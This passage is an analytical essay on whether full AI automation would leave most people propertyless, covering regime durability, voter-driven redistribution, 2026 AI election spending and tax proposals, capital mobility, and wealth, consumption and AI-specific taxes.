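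MacAskill thinks a single world power is reasonably likely but not necessary for such an order to last. One country could entrench its own constitution, and two countries could build machines that enforced a treaty between them. If defence became much easier than attack, each country could govern itself as it chose indefinitely. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use a short period of secure power to obtain a longer one. For example, a government that was secure for ten years could spend them developing the means to stay secure for fifty.

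This is a fair defense of the dystopia thesis, because a lasting oligarchy in one large country would be bad enough. Goldstein and Salib's objection remains strong against predictions about the whole world. The argument also shows only that people could preserve an order, and the same machinery could preserve a constitutional right to an income. The result would depend on who wrote the constitution and whether ordinary people still had any power then.

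### How long rulers have lasted

Without such machines, authoritarian regimes have seldom lasted for generations. In a 1999 review of such regimes since the Second World War, the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person 15, and single-party regimes 23. If a regime with an average life of 23 years faces the same risk of collapse every year, that risk is about 4.3 percent, and the regime has about a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. To give it an even chance, automation would have to cut the annual risk to about 0.7 percent, roughly a sixth of that level.

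A ruler's death accounts for little of the risk that a regime will fall. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. MacAskill worries that rulers who never aged could hold power indefinitely. That could greatly affect which values a regime kept, but it would make the regime only slightly less likely to fall.

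Quarrels among the powerful are more dangerous to such an order. Geddes attributes the short lives of military regimes largely to splits among officers, who would often rather return to their barracks than fight one another. Obedient machines wouldn't stop owners from quarrelling, and might make an attack more tempting if a faction could launch one without first persuading any troops.

Quarrels within a ruling class have sometimes benefited everyone else. Around 508 BC the Athenian aristocrat Cleisthenes, who was losing to a rival, won over the common people and gave them a much larger part in government. A faction of owners might do the same under full automation if ordinary people could still vote. If they couldn't, and had neither work nor weapons to offer, the faction would gain little by recruiting them.

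Rulers also make mistakes, and a regime that suppresses complaints has trouble discovering its own. Some scholars think China's central government tolerates news of local protests because it reveals what local officials would rather hide. Surveillance effective enough to prevent protests could therefore also deprive rulers of warnings. Better data might replace some of the lost information, but officials, whether human or machine, would need a reason to report bad news. A constitution that machines enforced to the letter would have a related problem, because nobody could fix an error its writers had failed to foresee.

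However firmly a ruling class controls its own country, rival states can still threaten it. An oligarchy governed Venice for 500 years after the city's leading families began to close the Great Council to outsiders in 1297. The families managed their rivalries with short terms of office and elaborate lotteries for choosing the head of state. When they ran short of money for a war against the Ottomans in the seventeenth century, they sold places in the nobility to rich newcomers. Their rule ended in 1797, when Napoleon's army threatened the city and the council voted to abolish itself.

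Venice shows that a few families can rule for many generations without cameras or robots. But it is famous because it was unusual, and most other medieval Italian republics fell to a single ruler or a stronger neighbour.

Power and wealth can stay in a few hands even after a regime falls. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Frantz found that about half of all changes of autocratic regime since 1946 replaced one autocracy with another. In Russia, Communist rule ended in 1991, and within a decade a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's oil and metal industries. For people without property, whether the next owners are equally few may matter more than how long any particular owners last.

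## Would voters and governments redistribute?

In a working democracy, people without property don't have to wait for a regime to fall, because they can vote themselves a share of what the owners have. If full automation ended most wages, most voters would live mainly on public payments and would have every reason to elect politicians who promised larger ones. The usual warning against high taxes would also lose much of its force. A tax on a surgeon's pay may lead her to operate less, but an heir's robots can produce just as much whatever he pays on their earnings. (He might save less or move his fortune abroad, which limits what such a tax can raise.)

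Voters might also become less tolerant of the rich. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that people who oppose wealth taxes while growth still depends on capitalism might think differently about taxing "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

### The voter in the middle

In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard turned this reasoning into a model. In it, the government taxes all income at one rate and shares the money out equally, and people vote on the rate. The poorer people are, the higher the rate they want, so the rate preferred by the median voter, whose income is in the middle, would beat any other in a majority vote.

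Suppose the average household receives $100,000 and the median household $70,000, roughly the American ratio. Taxes waste some income because people work less. In this example, a 30 percent tax wastes 4.5 percent of all income, a 60 percent tax 18 percent, and a 95 percent tax 45 percent. Suppose automation then triples the average to $300,000 while the median household's own income falls to $15,000.

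| Tax rate | Middle household's final income today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70,000 | $15,000 |
| 30% | $74,500 | $87,000 |
| 60% | $70,000 | $132,000 |
| 95% | $53,400 | $150,400 |

With this pattern of waste, the middle household's preferred tax rate equals the percentage by which its income falls below the average, which is 30 percent today and 95 percent after automation. The example understates the change, because after automation there would be little work left for taxes to discourage.

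### Why politicians would need the majority

Goldstein and Salib make the fullest case that democracies would redistribute. *Liberalism Forever* defends markets under democratic government as the best system even for the far future. Part of their case rests on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters the leader needs to stay in power.

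A leader with $1 billion to spend in a country of a million voters could give $1 million each to 1,000 generals and officials, if their support is enough to keep him in office. If he needs the support of 500,001 voters, he could give each of them only about $2,000, so he would do better to spend the money on clinics if they are worth $3,000 to every voter.

Voters do not need jobs to vote for redistribution. Goldstein and Salib consider the extreme case in which one private company owns all the AI labour, and argue that a majority could easily vote to seize the company or tax it heavily. They think this would hurt growth but would be stable as long as a small minority of voters generated most of the output. They point out that liberal societies have kept taxes on top earners high.

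The theory's weak point is its assumption that the leader still needs half the voters. If he could win with a few donors' money, or ignore a lost election because machines guarded him, the theory implies that he would pay off only the few people he still needed. American tax rates also haven't been very durable. The top income tax rate fell from 91 percent in 1963 to 28 percent in 1988, and it is now 37 percent.

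Goldstein and Salib also compare today's forecasts with Marx's. He saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, including pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis, but wages are now far higher than in his day. They think he went wrong because he "could not solve for the equilibrium", meaning that he projected the dangers forward without working out how markets and voters would react. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a similar criticism of the underclass story, which he thinks treats law and institutions as tools of owners.

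A forecast is suspect if it assumes that owners act and no one else responds. Welfare states proved Marx wrong, but they grew up when factories needed workers and armies needed conscripts, so his mistake is weaker evidence about a country that needs neither.

Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison with oil states. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi developed his account of such states for governments that live on income from abroad, which few citizens help to earn. Goldstein and Salib argue that a government taxing privately owned AI at home would depend on the citizens who owned the AI, since they could refuse to pay or shut down production. But if only a hundred families owned it, the government would depend on just those families. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, which may well be true once it has begun, but it would have to begin while ownership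 was still concentrated.

They do see one new danger to majority rule. If AI systems got the vote, copying them would be cheap, and whoever bought the most computing power could win elections. They suggest denying the vote to systems that obey their owners, or capping the share of votes AI systems can cast, and writing such rules into constitutions.

### What happened when inequality rose

The American record since 1980 fits the Meltzer-Richard model badly. The middle household received about 84 percent of the average income in 1980 and about 70 percent in 2023, so by the rule in the example its preferred tax rate should have risen from 16 to 30 percent. But federal taxes fell from about 18.5 percent of national output in 1980 to about 17 percent in 2024. Spending on pensions and health care grew, though the government borrowed to pay for part of it.

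Lane Kenworthy and Jonas Pontusson (2005) found that in most rich countries other than the United States, taxes and benefits offset more inequality as market incomes diverged in the 1980s and 1990s. Existing programmes did much of this automatically, by paying out more when more people lost work. The response was larger in countries where more people voted, and poorer Americans vote much less than richer ones.

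Researchers have several explanations for why voters don't choose more redistribution. Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in 2001 that people with below-average incomes can rationally oppose lasting redistribution if they expect to rise above the average. Other voters think the rich have earned what they have, and many misunderstand who pays a given tax. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) found that giving Americans information about inequality hardly changed which policies they wanted, except that support for raising the estate tax more than doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

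Full automation would remove the hope of rising through work, and it would be hard to argue that an heir had earned what his robots produced. But distrust of government and fear of driving the rich away could still lead voters to oppose redistribution. In November 2025, 78 percent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs. Hardly any of them would have paid it, but opponents had warned that rich families would leave and the country would lose the other taxes they paid.

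### Whose preferences become policy

Even a majority that wants redistribution may not get it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each change happened. When a fifth of affluent Americans supported a change, it happened about 18 percent of the time. When four fifths supported it, it happened about 45 percent of the time. Once they allowed for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

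Critics replied that the method can't easily separate the influence of groups that mostly want the same things. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that it would badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people even if that influence were substantial. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

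That is far from oligarchy. But middle-income people may usually get what they want because they agree with the affluent, and under full automation the two groups would disagree about the largest question in politics. The affluent in the study were at the 90th percentile of income and were mostly well-paid professionals. Automation would take away their salaries and give many of them the same interest in public payments as everyone else. Politicians would be more likely to keep listening to them if they listen now because such people are articulate and vote, rather than because they have money to give.

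### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the congressional elections of November 2026 with money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the industry's super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million across 68 seats. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its big donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

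AI political networks got little for their spending in the midterms. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In a New York primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI committees at $250 million and finds that most of the money in competitive races backed losers.

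Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

So money doesn't reliably beat an angry public. But these committees were fighting over regulation, partly against each other, and a tax on great fortunes gives the rich a much stronger reason to unite. On the same day, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of billionaires living in the state, sponsored by a health workers' union. It lost by 52.8 to 47.2 percent after billionaires spent $378 million against it (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

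The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. If that was right, the opponents spent less than 0.4% of the amount at stake, and the campaign was worth the money if it improved their chances by even half a percentage point. If fortunes and the tax grew tenfold, opponents could spend $3.8 billion, the same share of the amount at stake, on a campaign aimed at about as many voters.

Money may not have been decisive in the tax's defeat. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax, and so did the California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's California branch, which argued that a one-time tax wouldn't fix the state's finances. Billionaires also put a countermeasure on the ballot, Proposition 42, which passed narrowly and bans future state taxes on people's financial assets (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). The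 legislature can't override it, but voters could repeal it.

### Proposals, laws and polls

None of the federal proposals to share the gains from AI has become law. The most ambitious is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone about $1,000 a year. That dividend would have to grow 88-fold to provide the $88,000 a year in the earlier example, but the public would own shares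 in the companies instead of depending on a yearly budget.

Other politicians would tax AI and spend the money on workers:

- Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" in September, with taxes on technology companies to address job losses, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports.
- A bill that Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, described on 1 September would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care work if AI caused mass unemployment.
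- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on the energy that data centres use.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists further proposals from 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, made a "Token Tax" part of her platform. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on AI usage fees, with the money set aside for displaced workers. Amodei suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from AI models, which his own company would have to pay.

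Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that federal law currently taxes capital more lightly than labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, while five larger technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

The taxes on the rich that passed in 2026 were state taxes on high incomes. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million and that Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for higher incomes. The legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on incomes above $1 million. California's voters extended a higher tax rate on incomes over $371,000 on the same day they rejected the billionaire tax. These taxes do redistribute income, but an owner who never sells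 shares can have an enormous fortune and a modest taxable income.

Among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the number taxing people's total net wealth fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017. Public dividends are even rarer, and Alaska's is the best known. But France and Britain tax the local revenue of large digital companies, which could be a model for taxing AI companies.

Polls are much more favourable to redistribution than the law is. In a survey of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), which warns that the wording of the question may affect the answers. Support could also fall if opponents spent hundreds of millions of dollars campaigning against the proposal, which nobody has yet done.

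The best attempt to allow for this is *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), a survey by CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI. It showed people short arguments for and against 79 policies and then made them choose. Of these policies, 61 still had more supporters than opponents. Job training and other help for workers did clearly better than taxes or public ownership. Voters may therefore be keenest on the policies that would help least under full automation, since training is useful only if there are jobs to train for. A real campaign would also test support harder than one short counterargument does.

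### Acting early or late

Alexander thinks campaigning for a wealth tax now is less promising than making sure government stays democratic, since a democratic government would probably pass such a tax once AI had taken over the work. He suggests that the White House ask AI companies to train their systems to obey the US government over the company when the two conflict. That would protect the public from the companies, but it would also give whoever held office control of those systems, even if voters needed to remove that person.

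Waiting for voters to react is risky, because wages may keep rising until automation is well advanced. If automation first raised the average household's income from $100,000 to $150,000 and the middle household's from $70,000 to $105,000, the middle household's preferred tax rate would still be 30 percent. That rate would rise sharply only when wages collapsed, and by then strikes would have lost most of their power.

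Elections may also come too slowly to keep up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, and Americans would hold only one or two congressional elections in that time. Replacing the whole Senate takes six years, and a constitutional amendment needs the approval of 38 states. Until January 2029, any new federal tax on AI would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

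Voters could act in advance by passing a law that takes effect only if labour's share of income falls below some level. The law would cost owners nothing if the share never fell that far, so they would have less reason to fight it. But a later legislature could repeal it just as it became expensive, unless it were in a constitution. Owners can use the same method, as California's billionaires already have with Proposition 42.

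A public stake in AI companies would be harder to cancel than a promised payment, but the public's share of all capital could still shrink without a vote. Suppose a public fund owned half of all capital, earned 20 percent a year and paid out 5 percent of its value as dividends, while private owners earned the same return and saved 90 percent of it. After 50 years the fund would own about a fifth of the capital. To keep its half, it would have to limit the dividend to 2 percent, which would cut people's payments by more than half in the early years.

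## Could taxes reach owners whose capital can move?

A government that has the votes for redistribution still has to collect the money, and owners of capital can avoid taxes in ways that workers can't. Few people leave a country to avoid taxes on their wages, because they care where they live and who lives near them, but they care much less where their machines are. Trammell and Patel think this difference is probably the main reason governments already tax capital income more lightly than wages, and they expect full automation to make capital even more mobile.

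Owners don't have to ship a factory abroad to escape a tax. They can leave it where it is and build the next one elsewhere. Suppose two countries start with the same amount of capital, one of them introduces a tax, and owners put all their new investment into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year and owners reinvest everything, the untaxed country has twice as much capital as the taxed one after about eight years. If capital earns 100 percent, that takes about five months. (Total capital has to grow from two units to three, and the time needed is 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5, divided by the return.)

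Capital that wears out quickly can move abroad even faster, because owners can spend the replacement money there too. If machines in the taxed country lose 30 percent of their value a year, as AI chips do, the eight years become 14 months. Robots would also let investment go to places that now lack skilled workers. Trammell and Patel consider factories in international waters and in space, where no country collects taxes.

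Today's tax havens have small economies because few people live in them, so large countries can punish them without losing much. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. An automated haven could be much harder to punish. If a country with 1 percent of the world's capital attracted all new investment, it would have more than everyone else combined after 17 years at a return of 4 percent, or after three and a half years at 20 percent. In practice, a country would run short of land, power or chips before it absorbed that much. But a haven could become dangerous to punish with far less than half of the world's capital.

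Moving capital abroad can avoid taxes on capital located in a country, such as corporate tax, but not a tax on everything a resident owns worldwide. To escape that, the owner has to hide the wealth or emigrate, and the United States taxes its citizens even after they emigrate. Governments have also coordinated to some extent. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main enforcement rules.

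### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Who pays | What it slows | How owners avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on wealth | People with large fortunes | Saving, and so growth | Hide assets, undervalue private firms, emigrate |
| Tax on capital income | Owners, and workers while wages depend on capital | Saving and investment | Build abroad or book profits abroad |
| Tax on consumption | Everyone who spends | Very little, if the rate stays constant | Spend abroad or through a company, or don't spend |
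| Tax on land and other natural resources | Their owners | Almost nothing | Dispute the valuation |
| Tax on inheritance | Heirs | Saving, but less than a yearly tax does | Trusts, foundations, emigration |
| Tax on AI use | Users, through higher prices | Adoption of AI | Buy from foreign suppliers or change the unit of sale |
| Public ownership of shares | Taxpayers if the state buys, shareholders if it takes | Investment, if owners fear losing more | Put new projects in firms the public doesn't own |

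In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes once wages have shrunk. A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. Someone with $100 can spend it now, or invest it at 20 percent and have $619 after ten years. If the government takes a third of all spending, she can buy $67 worth of goods now or $413 worth then, so waiting still multiplies her purchases by 6.2. If the government instead takes half of each year's return, the $100 grows to only $259. A consumption tax also reaches existing fortunes when their owners spend them, and owners who still live and shop at home can't avoid it by building factories abroad.

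A flat consumption tax would collect relatively little from the richest owners because they spend a small share of their income. In the fully automated version of the hundred-household example, the ten richest households receive 70 percent of all income but account for only 19 percent of spending. They would pay 19 percent of a flat consumption tax, compared with 70 percent of a flat tax on capital income. The income they don't spend buys more capital. They could also avoid the tax by having a company buy what they want, since the purchase would count as investment.

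Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital. They agree that a progressive consumption tax would have much the same effect on incomes, because owners or their heirs eventually spend what they save. But owners might delay spending until a government lowers the rate, and a tax on spending leaves the machines, and the power that comes with them, with the same few owners.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider taxing capital at a later stage, when AI systems absorb much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. They treat the problem like harvesting from a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is about 4 percent. If the stock grows by 20 percent a year before tax, a 10 percent tax at first raises two and a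 half times as much as a 4 percent tax, but after about 17 years the 4 percent tax raises more each year. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems outside human control would let people tax them at all. The harvesting calculation is more useful for taxing human owners who reinvest nearly everything.

Economists agree most about taxing economic rent, the profit beyond what owners need to make an investment, because they would still invest. Suppose investors will build a chip factory if they expect to keep at least $10 million a year, and it earns $30 million. A 90 percent tax on the extra $20 million leaves them $12 million, so they still build it. A 70 percent tax on the whole $30 million leaves them $9 million, so they don't. In practice it is hard to tell rent from a reward for risk, since a very profitable company may be the one success among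 ten attempts. Rents may also be too small when people first need the money. Jackson and Kanik find that even if a monopoly sold all AI, taxing its profits couldn't at first compensate the workers whose pay fell. Until the profits had grown enough, the government would also have to tax people whose pay AI raised, such as engineers.

Land can't leave the country, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a government can't collect more than land earns, because nobody would keep a field if the tax on it exceeded the rent. If natural resources still earned 5 percent of income after tenfold growth, taxing away all of that income would give each American about $44,000 a year, half of the $88,000 in the earlier example. The tax would bring in most when land was scarce, which is also when rising rents would threaten to use up people's allowances. Officials would have to separate the value of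 a field from the value of its irrigation system, which is often difficult.

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than yearly taxes do, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But the tax comes only once a generation, and an owner who used medicine to live indefinitely would never pay it. In the earlier example of two families whose capital earned 20 percent, the government would have to take about 88 percent of the high-saving family's estate, and nothing from the other's, to stop the gap between them from growing. Trammell and Patel would also top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn.

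### Taxing AI itself

A tax on the tokens that AI models process is easy to explain but hard to design. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the commentator Dave Friedman, who objects that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a token and that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to a price of $10. A year later, the price would be 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times the price. Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes only on services that households buy, because if the government also taxed the AI that firms use to make other things, firms would sometimes choose a more wasteful method to avoid the tax.

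Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the base for such a tax to vanish. In their framework, production needs hardware, such as robots and chips, and instructions, which can come from people or AI software. AI can spread to whatever hardware is available, so under full automation hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all income. They conclude that only policies that reach hardware ownership, or the income from it, would permanently reduce inequality. They discuss a proposal for governments to auction a limited number of permits to build robots and data centres and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits, because they would have to pay before they built anything. Growiec and colleagues don't model how owners would respond to each policy, so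 their ranking doesn't show how much capital would leave.

Governments could also try to slow automation, for example with the tax on automated tasks that Falk and Tsoukalas suggest. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) compares a slowdown with a basic income funded by taxes on capital. In its model, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, and owners differ from workers only in being better at investing. Both policies reduce growth in the model, but the basic income works better because it shares out income that the machines have already produced, while a slowdown gives up output to keep wages high.

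Their production formula also implies that, if hours of work stay the same, labour keeps a share of income only if machines take over less than a certain percentage of the remaining tasks each year. That threshold is the growth rate that capital could sustain alone, multiplied by one minus the elasticity of substitution. With growth of 6 percent and an elasticity of 0.5, it is 3 percent. A tax on capital slows growth and so lowers the threshold, which makes labour's share more likely to disappear. Bond and Kremens estimated in 2024 that American automation was too slow to eliminate labour's share, but they relied on a forecast made before the AI agents of 2026.

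### Owning shares instead of taxing them

If the public owns part of a company, it keeps its stake when the company builds its next factory abroad. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to acquire stakes in AI companies early, partly to insure against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. If the U.S. government invested $1 trillion in shares that earned 5 percent a year for twenty years, the fund would be worth about $7,800 per American. At 20 percent, it would be worth about $113,000. The fund would be largest in the future where people needed it most. But the government would first have to raise the $1 trillion, and many of the fastest-growing firms don't sell shares to the public.

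Growiec and colleagues favour "universal basic capital", which gives every person a share of the income from capital. People couldn't sell or accumulate these holdings, because ownership would otherwise soon concentrate again. Of the policies they survey, only this one changes who owns the machines, and its payments grow automatically as the capital stock grows. It would also give capital owners less reason to lobby against raising a basic income.

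A state could go further and own everything. Trammell and Patel point out that this wouldn't require central planning, because AI-run firms could compete for customers while the state held all their shares. But state ownership would make everyone's income depend on whoever controlled the state. They think spreading power widely is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy.

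### When a tax on owners falls on workers

Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as they still earn wages. He assumes that savers insist on a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they save less, and capital becomes scarcer until the after-tax return recovers. Each worker then has less equipment, so wages fall.

In the formula used earlier, with an elasticity of 1.5, depreciation of 10 percent and savers who want 4 percent, capital settles at 31 units per worker and the wage at 2.06. Suppose the government takes half of the return after depreciation. Savers now need 8 percent before tax, so capital settles at 11 units and the wage falls to 1.33. The tax raises about 0.43 per worker. Even if workers receive all of that money, they end up with 1.76, less than the 2.06 they had without the tax, while savers still earn 4 percent on what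 they keep invested. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people can always spend their money instead of investing it.

This is a good reason not to start with heavy capital taxes while most people live on wages. The reason weakens as automation nears completion, because a smaller capital stock no longer lowers the wage if machines are perfect substitutes for people. The result also depends on savers who stop saving as soon as they earn less than 4 percent. A billionaire who invests because he enjoys building an empire may save just as much at 3 percent.

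Trammell and Patel concede that discouraging saving would do more harm in a fully automated economy, where saving would drive growth, than it does now, but they think limiting inequality justifies the tax. Weinzierl worries less about lost investment, because an economy that abundant could tolerate some. He adds that most countries already tax dividends and profits, whether or not the theory supports it, and that such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. He doubts that a large basic income would keep a society healthy, and would rather use the money to subsidise work, including work that people find meaningful but that pays nothing today.

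A government could use consumption and land taxes while wages matter and move to capital taxes later, roughly as Korinek and Lockwood suggest. But waiting would give the owners of capital more money to resist the change. If their fortunes grow by 18 percent a year, they will have 27 times as much to spend after twenty years.

### A simulated wealth tax

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, compared several policies in a simulation of 2,000 households where machines gradually take over about 95 percent of tasks. Without taxes, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. A wealth tax of 1 percent a year lowers it to 0.19, and 2 percent lowers it to 0.15. Higher rates don't reduce inequality further and mostly push wealth abroad. A 30 percent income tax that pays for a basic income leaves the coefficient at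 0.58.

The basic income may do more good than that figure suggests, because people who spend the money live better without becoming wealthier. The wealth tax makes households more equal partly by moving shares to the state, which gradually acquires a majority of them, so households together own less of the economy. A basic income also needs enough revenue. When Wossnig funded one with an income tax of only 15 percent, the government's debts grew without limit.

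The simulated tax meets few obstacles. The state receives shares at their value in the company's books, and share prices never fall. At a rate of 2 percent, owners hide about 1.5 percent of their wealth and move about 4 percent abroad. Wossnig takes his avoidance figure from a Swiss study, *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* by Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022), but that study found a far larger response. When a canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, declared wealth rose by at least 43 percent within six years. Swiss banks don't report their customers' wealth to the tax office, so a country with better information might lose less.

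In the simulation, machines also still need people for the remaining tasks, and returns fall as capital accumulates. It therefore leaves out the high returns that would let capital move abroad within months. The simulation supports the claim that taxing fortunes spreads wealth more than taxing income does, but the 0.15 figure is probably far too optimistic.

### Countries that own little AI

A wealth tax can't reach owners who live in another country, and most countries have no company at the frontier of AI. Wossnig also simulates a country like Britain that buys its AI from abroad. The supplier charges the British business a licence fee well above its own costs. The business deducts the fee as an expense, which leaves little profit for Britain to tax. In the simulation, about 13 percent of national output leaves this way every year, and the foreign owners use the money to buy British companies.

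| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on the value of AI services | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A levy on AI services collects the same amount wherever the servers are, because the customers are in Britain. Suppliers can still record the income in another country. When Wossnig's estimates allow for this, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The United States also treats such levies as discrimination against its companies. Under American pressure, Canada repealed its digital tax and India dropped a similar levy. A 30 percent tax on licence fees would exceed what most tax treaties allow.

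The 69 percent is closer to a worst case than a forecast. In the basic version, foreign owners can spend their income only on British assets. If they took all of it home as goods, they would own none of the capital, though output would fall to about 70 percent of its level in the basic version. Wossnig also assumes that AI suppliers can keep charging far more than their costs. Goldstein and Salib expect competition to hold suppliers' margins to about 1 percent, and Growiec and colleagues expect software to earn almost nothing in the long run.

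Free models could have the same effect. If the best downloadable models stayed only a few months behind the closed ones, importing countries could avoid most licence fees, but they would also have nothing to tax.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht thinks countries without frontier AI have more to fear than the United States does, because only American voters can tax or regulate the companies that build it. These countries' access to leading models also proved uncertain in 2026. According to Leicht, Anthropic's first list of organisations allowed to use its Mythos model included none outside the United States, and the US government later used export controls to cut off a leading model worldwide. He doubts that free models will keep up, because training costs are rising and Chinese firms seem to be moving away from free releases. He expects countries without frontier AI to grow richer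 but matter less and less.

Poor countries would also lose the catch-up growth described earlier, as the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021. The Philippines earns about 8 percent of its national income from call centres and similar services for foreign companies. If AI answered those calls for a tenth of the price, the country would have to export something else to pay for the oil it imports.

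But cheap imported AI could still make these countries much richer. If AI doubled a country's output from 100 to 200, licence fees of 13 percent would take 26 and leave 174. Even if fees took half of output, roughly the most extreme case in Wossnig's simulation, residents would have as much as before. Wossnig acknowledges that his model largely ignores the benefit of cheaper goods. Foreign ownership of the machines is a bigger danger than the fees. With fees at 13 percent, if capital earned 60 percent of output and foreigners owned 70 percent of it, another 84 would go abroad and residents would have only 90.

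A country could also stay far behind and do well. One with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States might always have about a tenth of American income per person. But if both grew by 18 percent a year, it would be as rich as the United States is now in 14 years, provided its own people owned the capital and kept reinvesting.

Leicht warns governments against shutting out American AI to build their own, because their firms would fall behind competitors using better tools. He would rather they traded for access. Countries can offer sites and electricity for data centres, and some make things AI companies can't easily get elsewhere, such as Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory chips and German factory equipment. He admits that none of these advantages is permanent. Full automation would eventually let others copy most of them, although sites and electricity would stay scarce.

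Countries can also buy shares in foreign AI companies while they still have something to sell. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Such holdings depend on foreign governments to protect them, and Western countries froze about half of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. Buying them is also expensive for poor countries. If shares returned 20 percent a year, $1,000 per person would grow to about $38,000 in twenty years, but the initial investment would cost India about $1.45 trillion, more than a third of its yearly output.

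## Would the owners themselves keep control?

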